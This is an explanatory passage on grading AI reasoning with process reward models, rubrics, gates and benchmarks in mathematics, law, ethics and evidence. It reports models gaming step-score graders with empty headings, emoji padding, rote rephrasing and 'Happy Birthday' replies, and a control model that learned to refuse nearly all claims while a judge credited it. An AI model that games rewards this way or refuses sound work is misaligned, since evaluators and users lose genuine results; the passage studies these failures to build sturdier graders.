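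When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the model wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". The process reward model scored these five steps between 0.93 and 0.98, though none of them contains a pattern, number or formula from the problem. The model then added steps that were just an emoji or a single word such as "nothing", which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Because even these scores were positive, each extra step raised the sum, which reached about 146.

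This is almost pure template-filling, though nobody had supplied a template. The model learned this pattern because the process reward model rated harmless headings as correct, and summing the step scores rewarded having more of them. Gao and colleagues confirmed the effect of summing by adding nonsense steps to correct solutions, or repeating one of the existing steps. The altered versions scored higher than the originals.

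They proposed two repairs, both of which made training more stable. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and turns any positive result into zero. With a threshold of 0.9, "Understand pattern" earns nothing, however many times it is repeated. *Delta* rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so the scores in the middle cancel out and adding steps no longer raises the total reward. However, Clip doesn't penalize empty steps. A difficult but sound step that scores 0.80 would lose 0.10, so writing a heading would still be safer.

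Setlur and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they rewarded the prover's chance of success after each step, without subtracting the chance before it. A strong prover can solve the problem as easily after a useless step as before it, so useless steps got a high reward. The model began every answer with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" in capitals and then restated the question. When it was asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, it restated the question, wrote down the right formula, and calculated 104,005 instead of 12,650. Rewarding the change in the prover's chance of success gives the rephrasing a reward of roughly zero.

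In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to adding up the step scores. They trained a process reward model on the OpenAI labels and used it to train small Alibaba models. In one example, a response to a geometry problem began with three steps that planned the work, followed by six that carried it out, some of them incorrectly. Adding up the scores made the planning more likely and the flawed work less likely. After enough rounds, the model planned and never solved anything. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average test score had fallen to about 30, below the model's 39.5 before training.

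Cheng and colleagues instead give the whole response the score of its worst step. A platitude that scores 0.98 is almost never the worst step, so adding one doesn't raise the score, and good steps can't make up for a bad one. Training stayed stable for far longer, but at training step 270 the model began to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to send nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scored such a reply as a harmless opening even though no solution followed. This happened in every run that relied on step scores alone.

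Adding a check of the final answer for a tenth of the problems prevented it. The resulting model averaged 53.3 over five mathematics tests, compared with 48 to 49 for models trained on either kind of reward alone. Almost all of the lead comes from one test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four tests, the three versions average within a point of one another. The experiment is good evidence that a few answer checks keep a model from exploiting step scores, but weaker evidence that combining the two rewards makes it better at mathematics.

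Averaging the scores still rewards length. Two substantial steps that score 0.60 and 0.70 average 0.65, and adding two platitudes at 0.98 raises the average to about 0.82. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, combined average step scores with an answer reward and got verbose, repetitive solutions. Average accuracy was lower than with answer rewards alone for all three models they trained: 35.3% against 37.2%, 47.3% against 49.9%, and 15.7% against 23.6%.

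They got better results by using step scores only to choose the training examples. Their method generates more responses than it needs, keeps the correct ones whose steps score best, and then rewards the model for its answers alone. The better version of the method reached 40.2%, 51.7% and 25.4% for the same three models. Step scores can still bias the selection, but raising them doesn't directly increase the model's reward.

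The filter is fairly crude. In a test on 2,000 responses, it discarded the lower-scoring half of the right answers, which removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. An AI judge found flaws in 6% of the model's right answers after training with the filter, compared with 8% after ordinary training on answers.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many ways to divide reasoning into steps and score them, including model judges and rules that matched intermediate values, with models of three sizes. None gave a useful training signal. A design that seemed plausible for linear algebra did not carry over to logic. All the models in these experiments were small by current standards, and a stronger grader would presumably detect that "Happy Birthday" solves nothing. But it would still have to score something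 other than correctness to detect that a step like "Establish formula" is also empty.

### Machine-checked proof

The strictest way to check a step is to write it in a formal language that a computer can verify. Lean is the best-known tool for this in mathematics. A person or an AI model writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If any inference fails, Lean rejects the proof.

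This is a different kind of check from a process reward model, which predicts whether a step is correct and can therefore be fooled. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws the same contrast for a wider range of tasks. Its system builds solutions from components that declare their input and output types, and a program checks every step against those declarations. This check needs no step labels, but it covers only what the declarations specify, so if a component has to return a number, a wrong number may pass.

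Formal tools can also help train ordinary graders. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites a 2026 example in which Kamoi and colleagues trained step verifiers with formal verification tools instead of human annotation.

Lean would reject most of response B before checking any of it, because sentences like "this is an important decision" can't be expressed in its language. It would also reject the conclusion, which doesn't follow without the missing comparison between the quarters. But Lean does accept steps that are true and useless. A proof about prime numbers can establish that 2 + 2 = 4, never use the result, and still pass. Anyone can test for such a step by deleting the line and running the checker again. If the proof still passes, it did not need that line.

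A valid proof may still prove something other than what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 11 − 12 equals 0. Suppose the ten shops' lead had fallen from 12 points to 11, and someone used natural numbers to define the change as the new lead minus the old one. Lean would accept a proof that the change was zero, and every inference in it would be sound, even though the lead had fallen by a point. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. Someone has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended.

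Most reasoning is never formalised. In response A, "12 − 11 = 1" is easy to formalise, but the suggestion that a better location may be keeping the ten shops ahead is harder, because it depends on facts about customers and streets that nobody has written down as axioms. Whether a one-point gain is worth the price of the system depends on costs that aren't in the question.

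## How does a rubric set a minimum of content?

A rubric sets a minimum of content when its criteria specify how much a step must contain to earn any credit. This *minimum-content threshold* gives someone grading ordinary prose a more definite test than whether a sentence is present, though a less definite one than the rules of a formal proof. The threshold depends on both the wording of the criteria and the rule that turns the grader's verdicts into a score. A strict criterion has little effect if a response can easily make up the lost points elsewhere.

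### Rewriting a weak criterion

Suppose the shop chain's rubric gives two points to a response that "considers alternatives". Response B earns them with "Other factors may also have influenced the outcome." The criterion is at fault, not the grader, because that sentence does loosely consider alternatives.

The rubric first needs to name the inference the task requires. In the example of the ten shops, a useful alternative explanation has to account for the lead they already had before they had the system, so a sales campaign that started last quarter wouldn't qualify. Whoever writes the rubric therefore has to work through the problem first, which is harder in fields such as law and ethics, where experts may not agree on the inference.

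The next job is to state the least content that counts. A word count would be easy to apply, but it rewards padding. An eighty-word minimum, for example, would pass B and fail A, which is shorter. A description of the content works better:

> **Alternative explanation (2 points).** The response names something other than the stock system that could already have put the ten shops ahead in the earlier quarter. Any plausible explanation counts, in any wording and at any length. Quote the words that name it. If there are none, give 0.
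>
> *Earns 0:* "Other factors may also have influenced the outcome."
>
> *Barely earns 2:* "The shops that adopted it may have been stronger all along."
>
> *Clearly earns 2:* "They may have better locations."

An experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggests how much the wording of criteria matters. The researchers took a model's answers to 300 questions in each of four fields, added the name of a checklist item without any analysis of it, and had a model judge rescore them. The score stayed the same for only 37 of the 300 answers in medicine, compared with 195 in science. Many medical criteria check whether a response mentions something, while the science criteria require work, such as deriving a threshold energy from a given physical principle. The science rubrics are also much shorter (7.5 criteria on average, compared with 27 to 32 in the other fields), so the wording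 may not explain the whole difference.

The instruction to copy out the words makes it harder for a grader to give credit for a general impression. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a filter for flattery, where the judge has to copy out any sentence in which a response praises the user's question or itself. Other systems leave it out, such as the training judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which returns only "true" or "false" for each criterion. A careless grader could still copy out B's line about other factors and accept it, but anyone who reviews the grading can then quickly spot the mistake.

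Compound criteria also cause trouble. "Compares the two quarters correctly" requires both a comparison and a correct result. C makes the comparison but gets the subtraction wrong, so a grader who can only say yes or no must either overlook the error or deny that there was a comparison. It is better to use separate criteria for making the comparison and getting it right. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told the model that wrote their rubrics to put exactly one scoring point on each line, write no more than eight lines, and not pad the list to reach eight.

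### Criteria for what should be absent

A rubric needs absence criteria to catch unsupported jumps and restatements. For the shop question, these could be "The response does not reach a conclusion without a reason that uses the figures" and "The check does not merely repeat or praise earlier steps," both of which B fails.

The wording has to make clear which verdict is the good one. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, phrases each pitfall as something to avoid, so a score of 1 means that the response avoided it. Xie and colleagues do the reverse, and their judge answers "true" when the response made the mistake. Either convention works, but a rubric that mixes them will end up rewarding some of the mistakes. *MetaRubric* (2026) converts both kinds to a single scale:

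> fulfilment = b + (1 − 2b) × a

Here *a* is the judge's score for how far a condition is present, and *b* is 1 if the condition should be absent and 0 if it should be present. If the judge gives a pitfall a score of 0.8, its fulfilment is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

Absence criteria should not earn points, because an empty response meets most of them. If a rubric gave two points for "contains no arithmetic errors", B would earn them by doing no arithmetic, while C would miss them because it attempted the arithmetic and made errors. *MetaRubric* avoids this by counting each criterion as its weight × (fulfilment − b), so that avoiding a pitfall earns nothing and failing to avoid it deducts the full weight. But a deduction for arithmetic errors can still lower only C's score, so the rubric also needs criteria that an empty response fails.

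### Other methods and short answers

A criterion that names the inference can easily prescribe a method too. For example, "Subtracts 11 from 12" would fail a response that divides 112 by 111 and finds that the ten shops gained about 0.9% on the others. "Compares the size of the lead before and after the system" would accept either calculation.

Thresholds can also penalise experts who write little. An analyst might tell the chain, "No, they led by 11% before the system and by 12% after it." That sentence contains a claim, the evidence and the comparison, but a rubric that expects each in a separate section would mark most of them as missing. Letting one passage meet several criteria solves much of this problem. Grading fairly is harder when an expert leaves out a step because it seems obvious, a problem the annotators of o4-mini's terse solutions had. If the response is for people who need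 that step, it seems right to deduct points for the omission, even if the writer knew the step.

### Examples and test cases

Graders also need to know what separates one score from the next. Huang and colleagues define every criterion by a description, a weight and an ordered set of score levels, and they give the judge in their flattery filter examples on both sides of the line. "This is a great question" counts as praise for the question, and "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not. For the check in the shop example, the levels might look like this:

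| Points | What the check contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No comparison of the two quarters | "I have reviewed every step above and confirm that the reasoning is consistent." |
| 1 | The earlier lead, but not how its size compares | "They were ahead before they had it, too." |
| 2 | A comparison with an error in it | "12 − 11 = 2, so the lead has grown by two points." |
| 3 | A correct comparison | "12 − 11 = 1, so the lead has grown by one point." |

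The last design step is to test the threshold on responses the designers know are empty. They can produce these by telling a model to fill in the template without solving the problem, or by replacing the essential step of a sound response with a platitude. If the grader passes them, the threshold is too low. The test also needs some short, sound responses, because a rubric that requires too much can also reject every empty response. "Names at least two causes and supports each with a figure" would reject B, but also A, which names one cause and gives no figure for it.

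Small edits to real answers can show what a rubric rewards. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, paraphrasing a medical answer without changing its meaning raised its score by an average of 1.1 points out of 100, so changes of about that size mean little. Naming an item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. The researchers could therefore see, before training any model, that the rubric rewarded naming items and barely penalized leaving out the main point. However, designers can only test the empty responses they think of, and a model in training may find others.

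### From verdicts to a score

Most rubrics combine the verdicts in a weighted sum:

> score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each *w* is the weight of a criterion, and each *s* is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the chain's weights are 1 for the claim, 1 for the evidence, 2 for the alternative explanations, 3 for the check and 1 for the conclusion, for a total of 8. If the grader judges only whether each part is present, A, B and C all score 8 out of 8.

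Suppose a lenient grader rejects B's check, which contains no comparison, but accepts the rest of B. B then scores 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5. C also scores 5, because only its check is wrong. B, which has no reasoning, therefore gets the same total as C, which has one arithmetic slip.

A *gate* separates B from C by cancelling the whole score of any response that fails one chosen criterion. If the check has to contain a specific comparison of the two quarters, B fails and scores 0, while C makes the comparison and keeps its 5 points. A *cap* is milder, and limits a response that fails the criterion to, say, 2 points. A *minimum rule* gives the whole response the score of its weakest part, as Cheng and colleagues did with reasoning steps.

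| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, presence only | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted sum, lenient grader | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| The same verdicts, with a gate on the comparison | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| The same verdicts, with a cap of 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| The same verdicts, with a minimum rule | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, strict grader | 8 | 1 | 5 |

When verdicts are all or nothing, the minimum rule penalizes C as much as B. If the check is graded using its score levels, C's weakest part would earn two thirds of its points and B's would earn none. A plain sum can also work, as the last row shows. A strict grader who applies a threshold to every part gives B one point, for its conclusion. So the gate mainly protects against lenient grading of the other parts.

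*Rubrics as Rewards* defines an Essential criterion as one whose omission makes the response invalid, but the label alone does not enforce this. When the method adds up the weights of the criteria a response meets, a response that misses an Essential criterion loses only the points for that criterion and can still earn points for others. The paper's alternative is to show the judge the whole list and ask for a single score, which leaves the judge to decide how much an omission matters.

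### Gates in practice

*CARE* (2026) uses one of the simplest gates, multiplying the ordinary score by 1 or 0 for each pass-or-fail criterion, so one violation makes the product zero. Huang and colleagues describe a veto that works the same way. In early training runs, their model learned to exploit particular criteria, so they looked through responses with suspiciously high scores and turned the patterns they found into a separate rubric. This rubric gives a zero to any response that opens by praising the user's question or that praises itself.

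B's check describes its own reasoning as "consistent, balanced", so B would probably trigger this veto. But the veto detects self-praise, which often accompanies empty reasoning, and deleting the praise would be enough for B to avoid it. A sound response that ended with "This is a comprehensive answer" would score zero.

A hard gate also magnifies grading errors. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects a valid check 5% of the time. In a weighted sum, response A loses three of its eight points when this happens, or 0.15 points on average. With a gate it loses all eight, or 0.4 points on average. With four such gates and independent errors, about 19% of sound responses would score zero (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). Gates therefore work better for criteria that graders can apply reliably, such as whether a response compares two given figures, than for matters of taste.

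Some designs make the gate less strict. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cancels the score if a response fails one essential criterion (scores below 0.5) or only partly meets two. If the check were essential, C's two thirds would count as partly meeting it, and C would keep its score unless the grader also gave it only partial credit on a second essential criterion. *MetaRubric* takes the lowest of several assessments of each criterion, adds up the results, and caps the total according to how well supported the response is.

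A rubric can also tie criteria together, so that a response gains little from meeting the easy ones without the hard ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a language model sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups, and a response gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the shop chain put the evidence and the check in one group worth 4 points. If a model gets the check right only 10% of the time, supplying the evidence raises its expected score by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 points, compared with a full point if the evidence were scored separately.

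One of the paper's examples is a question from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. Repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident earns 8 points, and listing urgent warning signs earns 10. The new version has four groups, and the model rewrites each as a short description that ends with a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's points. For example, the group on recognising an emergency fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent.

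When the researchers made the same edits to medical answers but grouped the original criteria without rewording them, naming an item no longer raised the score, and the average change went from +7.3 to −0.3. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test had not lowered the score when the criteria were simply summed, but it lowered the score by 5.8 points under the rewritten groups, which included failure clauses. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points with the original wording and 2.2 with the rewritten criteria, perhaps because many answers had already failed the group that advice belonged to. The group scores are also still added together, so a response can make up for failing one group by passing another.

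This is compatible with the advice to split compound criteria, because a grader can judge the comparison and the arithmetic separately, and the scoring rule can then require both. In the paper's training runs, giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues against treating a rubric as an unordered checklist. Its method uses a graph of how the criteria depend on one another to adjust each score. In the shop example, the conclusion could depend on the check, so B would get little or no credit for a "no" that it had not supported. However, someone has to draw the right graph for every question, and a wrong link would take credit away from sound work.

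### Rubrics for mathematical solutions

Three systems for grading mathematics set the minimum in different places. Yuan and colleagues, who catalogued the Miracle Steps, set it in the wording of the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a separate ten-point rubric for each problem, following three principles. The criteria had to target known kinds of failure, such as by denying credit for a jump that no derivation supports; follow the general structure of a proof, from strategy through calculation to conclusion; and be fair to any valid method. The model's instructions ban terms such as "rigor" and "clear thinking" and call for actions that a grader can observe, such as writing the distance formula correctly.

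The instructions include a sample rubric for proving that the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4) form a square. Six of the ten points are for verifying a full set of sufficient conditions. Showing only that the four sides are equal does not earn all six, because any rhombus has equal sides. The other four points are easier to get without doing any work. One is for announcing a strategy, and three are for citing a theorem, stating the conclusion and leaving no gaps. A response could state a plan to show that the sides are equal and one angle is right, show neither, and then conclude that the shape is a square for those reasons. A lenient grader might give it two or three points, but a gate on the six-point part would reduce its score to zero.

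Gemini then scored many solutions against these rubrics, and the team trained a small model, the Rubric Reward Model, to reproduce the scores. To test how well it detected unsound reasoning, they counted every score below 10 as a warning, the cut-off that worked best. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are justified with the share of unsound solutions that get a warning (1 is perfect). The Rubric Reward Model scored 0.693, compared with 0.549 for a model given only a list of the six kinds of flawed success and 0.381 for a process reward model.

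Lower scores were associated with worse reasoning: 98.2% of the solutions that scored 0 were unsound, compared with 17.6% of those that scored the full 10. When people checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores, they found only 19 too high or too low, so most of the missed cases probably come from gaps in the rubrics or from the small model's imperfect imitation of Gemini. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the scorer may undervalue valid reasoning of a kind it has not seen, because it stays fixed while the model in training improves.

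Xie and colleagues tie each criterion to a numbered step because a single score for a whole response can reward incorrect steps and punish correct ones. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions that reached the right answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions that didn't. To write the rubrics, GPT-5 solved each of about 16,000 problems several times and compared its correct solutions with its flawed ones. SUGGEST items describe the main steps, PITFALL items describe likely errors, and BONUS items describe especially clever or efficient reasoning. A judge decides which items apply to a response and at which step.

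The items of each type share a fixed total: 0.8 for SUGGEST, −1.0 for PITFALL and 1.0 for BONUS. With four SUGGEST items, each is worth 0.2, so a longer rubric doesn't offer more points. A step that matches no item earns nothing, however well it reads. An empty step can still distort the scores of later steps, because the method compares each step's points with those at the same step number in the model's other attempts at the problem. If one attempt opens with an empty "Understand the problem" step, the method compares its first real step with the second step of the others.

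One of their sample rubrics also shows how a list of expected steps can penalise another valid method. The problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and asks for xy + 1/(xy). The three SUGGEST items are to multiply the two equations, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, and subtract 2 to get 10. A student could instead solve for x, find that xy is either 5 + 2√6 or 5 − 2√6, and add the reciprocal, which also gives 10. This method is slower but valid, and on a literal reading it meets none of the three items. It also misses the BONUS item for getting the result without solving for x or y, which is worth 1.0, more than the three SUGGEST items combined. The student would keep only the separate reward for a right answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics from a single model may favour the kind of reasoning that model tends to use, though they tried to limit this by sampling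 several solutions to each problem.

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasoningMath-Plus, a test of 150 problems. For each problem, people wrote a *minimal reasoning skeleton*, a list of 2 to 10 assertions that are necessary for the solution and together sufficient. A model judge compares each step of a response with the skeleton. It accepts paraphrases, but the step has to make a definite claim.

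A skeleton sets a real minimum only if its own assertions have content, and those in the paper's main example have very little. The task is to find the highest-scoring way to combine the numbers 78, 2, 13, 91, 1 and 30 to make 6. Each addition or subtraction earns 1 point, each multiplication or division earns 2, and reaching the target earns 6. The skeleton's last step is to verify that the expression is correct and achieves the maximum score. The reference solution gives (78 ÷ 2 ÷ 13) + (91 − 1) ÷ 30, which earns 14 points, and includes no proof of its claim that this is the maximum.

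That score isn't the maximum. The expression 1 ÷ (91 × 13 ÷ 78 − 30 ÷ 2) also equals 6, uses the same six numbers, and earns 15 points. (Its intermediate steps involve fractions, which the question doesn't forbid.) A solver can satisfy "Verify that the score is the maximum" just by claiming that it is. A stronger assertion would include the argument that 15 is the maximum. Earning 16 points would take five multiplications and divisions, and these can't make 6 because 91 is the only number on the list with a factor of 7, so nothing can cancel that factor.

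The scoring formula for this test is called HCRS, short for Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score. It starts with the share of valid steps, on a scale of 0 to 10, and subtracts two penalties. One is for a length that differs from the reference solution:

> length penalty = 4 × r × eʳ, where r = |steps − reference steps| ÷ reference steps

The penalty is 1.5 times as large if the response is shorter than the reference, and it never exceeds 3 points. The other penalty, for the first error, takes off up to 5 points. It is largest when the error comes early, since later steps may build on it. If the only error in a five-step solution is in the first step, the score is 8 points for the valid steps minus the 5-point penalty, or 3. Across the models tested, the two penalties together took off roughly 3 points on average.

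The length penalty discourages padding, but it discourages brevity more, so terse experts lose points even when their reasoning is valid. Suppose the reference has five steps and an expert solves the problem in three valid steps. Then r is 0.4, the penalty is about 3.6 before the limit is applied, and the expert scores 7.0. Someone who takes seven valid steps scores 7.6.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a judge without the skeleton. They gave it only the problem and the right answer, and told it to decide whether each step was correct, consistent and helpful in solving the problem, quoting key points to support each verdict. Its scores agreed better with those of human annotators, with a weighted kappa of 0.608 compared with 0.436 for the skeleton-based score (1 is perfect agreement). This is surprising because the annotators gave up to seven of their ten points for covering the skeleton's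 steps, which should have favored the judge that could see it. The researchers attribute the result to the judge without the skeleton being better at recognising valid solutions that differed from the skeleton.

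## How is reasoning graded when there is no single right answer?

In law, ethics, professional advice and judgments about evidence, there is no answer key, so graders usually compare a written argument with criteria that experts wrote. Template-filling is hardest to catch in these fields. A legal memo that skips the essential step can still reach a conclusion that many lawyers would defend, whereas a mathematical solution with the same gap will often end in an answer that a key shows to be wrong. These fields also have conventional formats that are common in training text and easy to imitate.

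### Law

American legal scholars often divide legal reasoning into four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). Suppose Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50. The issue is whether the contract falls under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a set of US commercial rules, or under the common law. The rule is that the UCC governs sales of goods, meaning movable things, while the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. The application is that a bike is a good, and the conclusion is that the UCC governs the contract.

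Applying the rule to the facts is the easiest step to fake, because a writer can state both and then announce the result. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) scores explanations separately for correctness and analysis. An explanation is correct if it doesn't misstate the rule, the facts or the outcome and has no errors of logic or arithmetic. It contains analysis if it draws the inferences from the facts that matter under the rule. An explanation that only restates the rule and the facts before giving the right outcome therefore counts as correct but gets no credit for analysis. In the paper's bike example, the explanation has to say that "a bike is a good" to get that credit. Graders use an answer guide for each task that lists the inferences a response needs.

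GPT-4, the best model in the study, averaged 82.2% for correctness and 79.7% for analysis. GPT-3.5 averaged 58.5% and 44.2%, a much wider gap. Some explanations gave only a prediction, and others repeated the facts and the rule. The averages aren't enough to determine how many explanations were both correct and analytical. For GPT-4, the share could be from about 62% to 80%.

*LegalBench* covers only questions with objectively correct answers, so a model that gives an empty explanation and guesses the wrong outcome still loses credit for correctness. Contested cases have no single right answer, so graders can't apply that penalty. Following the IRAC format (issue, rule, application, conclusion) is also becoming a weaker sign of reasoning. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) notes that IRAC is increasingly common in legal benchmarks and prompts. A model that fills in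 the four headings on request may only be following instructions.

German law students learn a similar format. They name the legal norm, define its elements, show how the facts meet each element (*Subsumtion*), and state the result. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI systems on German exam cases, using a 100-point rubric that scores ten aspects of each answer. They warn that fluent writing can hide a missing *Subsumtion*. But they also think the format helps graders, because each step should correspond to an identifiable part of the answer.

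When the strongest systems in the study, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, failed, they typically wrote answers of more than 2,000 words that earned at most half marks for *Subsumtion* and for depth. Open models more often wrote well-formed arguments from the wrong legal norms. A right decision based on flawed *Subsumtion* was rare.

Some newer rubrics try to make the application step harder to fake. *RuleWeaver* (2026) requires an answer to connect each sub-issue to concrete facts, to cite each rule where it is applied and not just in a list at the end, and to use the conclusions of earlier steps in later ones. To meet these criteria, a writer has to say which fact satisfies which rule, which is most of what applying a rule involves. *PLawBench* (2026) also grades the order of the steps. In a copyright case, an answer fails the requirement if it discusses infringement before establishing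 the status of the work. An answer can get the order right with headings alone, though, so a rubric that grades order also needs a criterion that requires a finding under each heading.

### Professional advice

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public rubric collection for law and finance. The 182 professionals recruited for it wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria with weights from −10 to 10. The legal criteria have separate categories for stating the law accurately and applying it to the facts. One finance category covers whether a response gives enough formulas, steps and data for another professional to review, reproduce or challenge the work. On the hardest tasks, the best models of late 2025 scored 0.39 out of 1 in finance and 0.37 in law. A common failing was reaching a correct conclusion through incomplete or opaque reasoning.

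One of the finance questions asks how a bank can keep enough easily sold assets during a market shock without selling some of them in a hurry. A criterion worth 10 points requires at least three numerical warning signs, such as the use of a credit line rising above 78%. Platitudes like "monitor liquidity closely" don't meet this criterion, but a model can meet it by inventing three thresholds, with no reason for choosing 78% over 60%. Another criterion could require the response to derive at least one threshold from the size of the shock in the question.

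*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) measured how often model-written professional documents contain the expected kind of content and how often that content is right. Its 11 tasks include summarising legal cases and writing clinical notes, and each has a checklist of required items. The models, which are now old, supplied content for more than 67% of the items, but when a model judge compared the items with an expert's version, the best model's F1 score was only 26.8%. Strict matching may explain part of the gap, since an item can fail for leaving out a detail of the expert's version. Even so, a grader who checked only whether the content was present would have greatly overrated these documents.

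### Ethics

*MoReBench* (2025) grades how a model reasons about a moral dilemma, whatever it decides. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote its 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3 and belongs to one of five dimensions: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, explaining how the considerations bear on one another, giving helpful guidance, and avoiding harmful advice.

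The main results cover the private reasoning of 14 models. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those on how considerations bear on one another. (The second figure is the average from the paper's results table; its text gives 41.5%.) The first figure is less informative because even an empty response meets criteria that only require something to be absent. Comparisons between models are also uncertain, because longer reasoning tends to meet more criteria and the graded text for closed models is usually a summary. However, the low scorers did write some empty steps. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote only that it should "provide a balanced analysis that considers multiple ethical frameworks and practical solutions".

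A sample rubric shows how hard it is to exclude such steps. In the dilemma, a climbing team has one chance this season to collect medical data near a Himalayan summit. Alex, the most reliable climber, shows mild signs of altitude sickness, and a rescue would be nearly impossible. Maya, the team's physiologist and Alex's friend, wants to go on. The rubric offers 45 points for things to include and deducts for two things to avoid, each with a weight of −3. Here is an answer that adds almost nothing to the question:

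> The choice is between the research and Alex's safety. The implications of both options must be considered. Several moral issues are involved, such as safety, duty of care and the loss of research. Alex is the strongest climber. Turning back would cost the team its grant funding and damage the researchers' reputations, and Maya wants to go on. In this case, the team should turn back. This conclusion is in line with the values above.

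On a literal reading, this answer earns 21 of the 45 points. It gets two points for stating that the implications of each option must be considered, and another two for confirming that the conclusion fits the values mentioned. *MoReBench* also gives credit for avoiding the two faults, which brings the total to 27 of 51. Replacing "turn back" with "push on" in the recommendation would leave the score unchanged. The criterion most likely to catch the problem, explaining how the reasoning justifies the conclusion, is worth only three points.

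The researchers tested whether their rubrics favour one verdict. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. The rubrics also separated strong arguments from weak ones, but the weak ones were written to reflect the reasoning of an average middle schooler who decides quickly and overlooks most of the people affected. The test did not include weak answers that are polished and cover every heading but argue for nothing.

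### Judgments about evidence

In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) studied whether training can teach a model to refuse to act on a claim when the evidence isn't good enough. Each task presents a claim with a statistical flaw, such as a confounding factor or a survey that many people did not answer, and tells the model to act on it. The prompt doesn't invite the model to question the claim. For the shop chain, the prompt might be "The ten shops with the system sell 12% more, so draw up a plan to buy it for the others."

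Yin compared four related models with 14 billion parameters each. The first was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the second was trained for general reasoning. The third was Qwen2.5 after training on 1,063 tasks with suitable responses, followed by reinforcement learning with a model judge. The fourth was a control trained the same way, except that each task was paired with a response to a different task.

| Model | Correct refusals when told to act | Correct refusals when asked to evaluate | Sound claims wrongly refused |
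|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 75–85% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning | 10% | 60–75% | 28.5% |
| Trained on refusals | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Scrambled control | 5% | 7.5% | 91.1% |

The refusal rates are based on 40 responses per model, and the last column on an automatic judge's verdicts on up to 281 sound claims. The original model already refused most flawed claims when asked to evaluate them, so the training may mainly have taught it to do so without being asked.

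Yin recorded the decision separately from the checking behind it. One field records whether the response made an active numerical check or comparison, which all four models almost never did. Another records a *format shell*, which Yin defines as template-like verification without substantive checking. Response B's claim to have "reviewed every step above" would be a format shell even if its conclusion were right.

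Yin gives no rate for format shells. The paper concludes that training produced no new format shell, on the grounds that the trained model declared the evidence insufficient exactly as often as it correctly refused. This shows only that the model's declarations matched its decisions. A model that always wrote "I have verified the figures and they are insufficient" and then refused would match just as well.

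The trained model's refusals had content because they named the specific flaw in each claim. In the shop example, "the ten shops may have been stronger all along" is a real reason that needs no arithmetic. But it would apply equally well if the ten shops had been only 2% ahead before they had the system, and then the case for buying it would be much better. Telling the two situations apart requires comparing the figures. Yin found a similar pattern on problems with a formal answer. After training, the model said that information was missing 58 percentage points more often, but was no better at solving the problems.

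The scrambled control shows how a grader can give credit for the wording of a refusal even when the response contains no real judgment. The automatic judge, which also supplied the training rewards, scored 56.2% of the control's responses as correct, while raters who didn't know which model had written them accepted 5.0%. The control had learned to reject almost everything, and the judge probably marked responses as correct because they were worded as refusals.

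The study has one author and covers one model family. The 40 responses per model come from repeated runs of only eight task templates, and the training tasks were of the same kinds, so the perfect score may partly reflect recognition of familiar flaws. Training on example responses alone also reached 100%, so we can't tell whether the reinforcement learning added anything. The masked raters were AI models, and Yin did not record which ones. They agreed on all 160 responses in the main test but saw only the final part of each, so the near-zero rate of numerical checking may leave out some checks made earlier in the reasoning.

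### Who decides what is enough?

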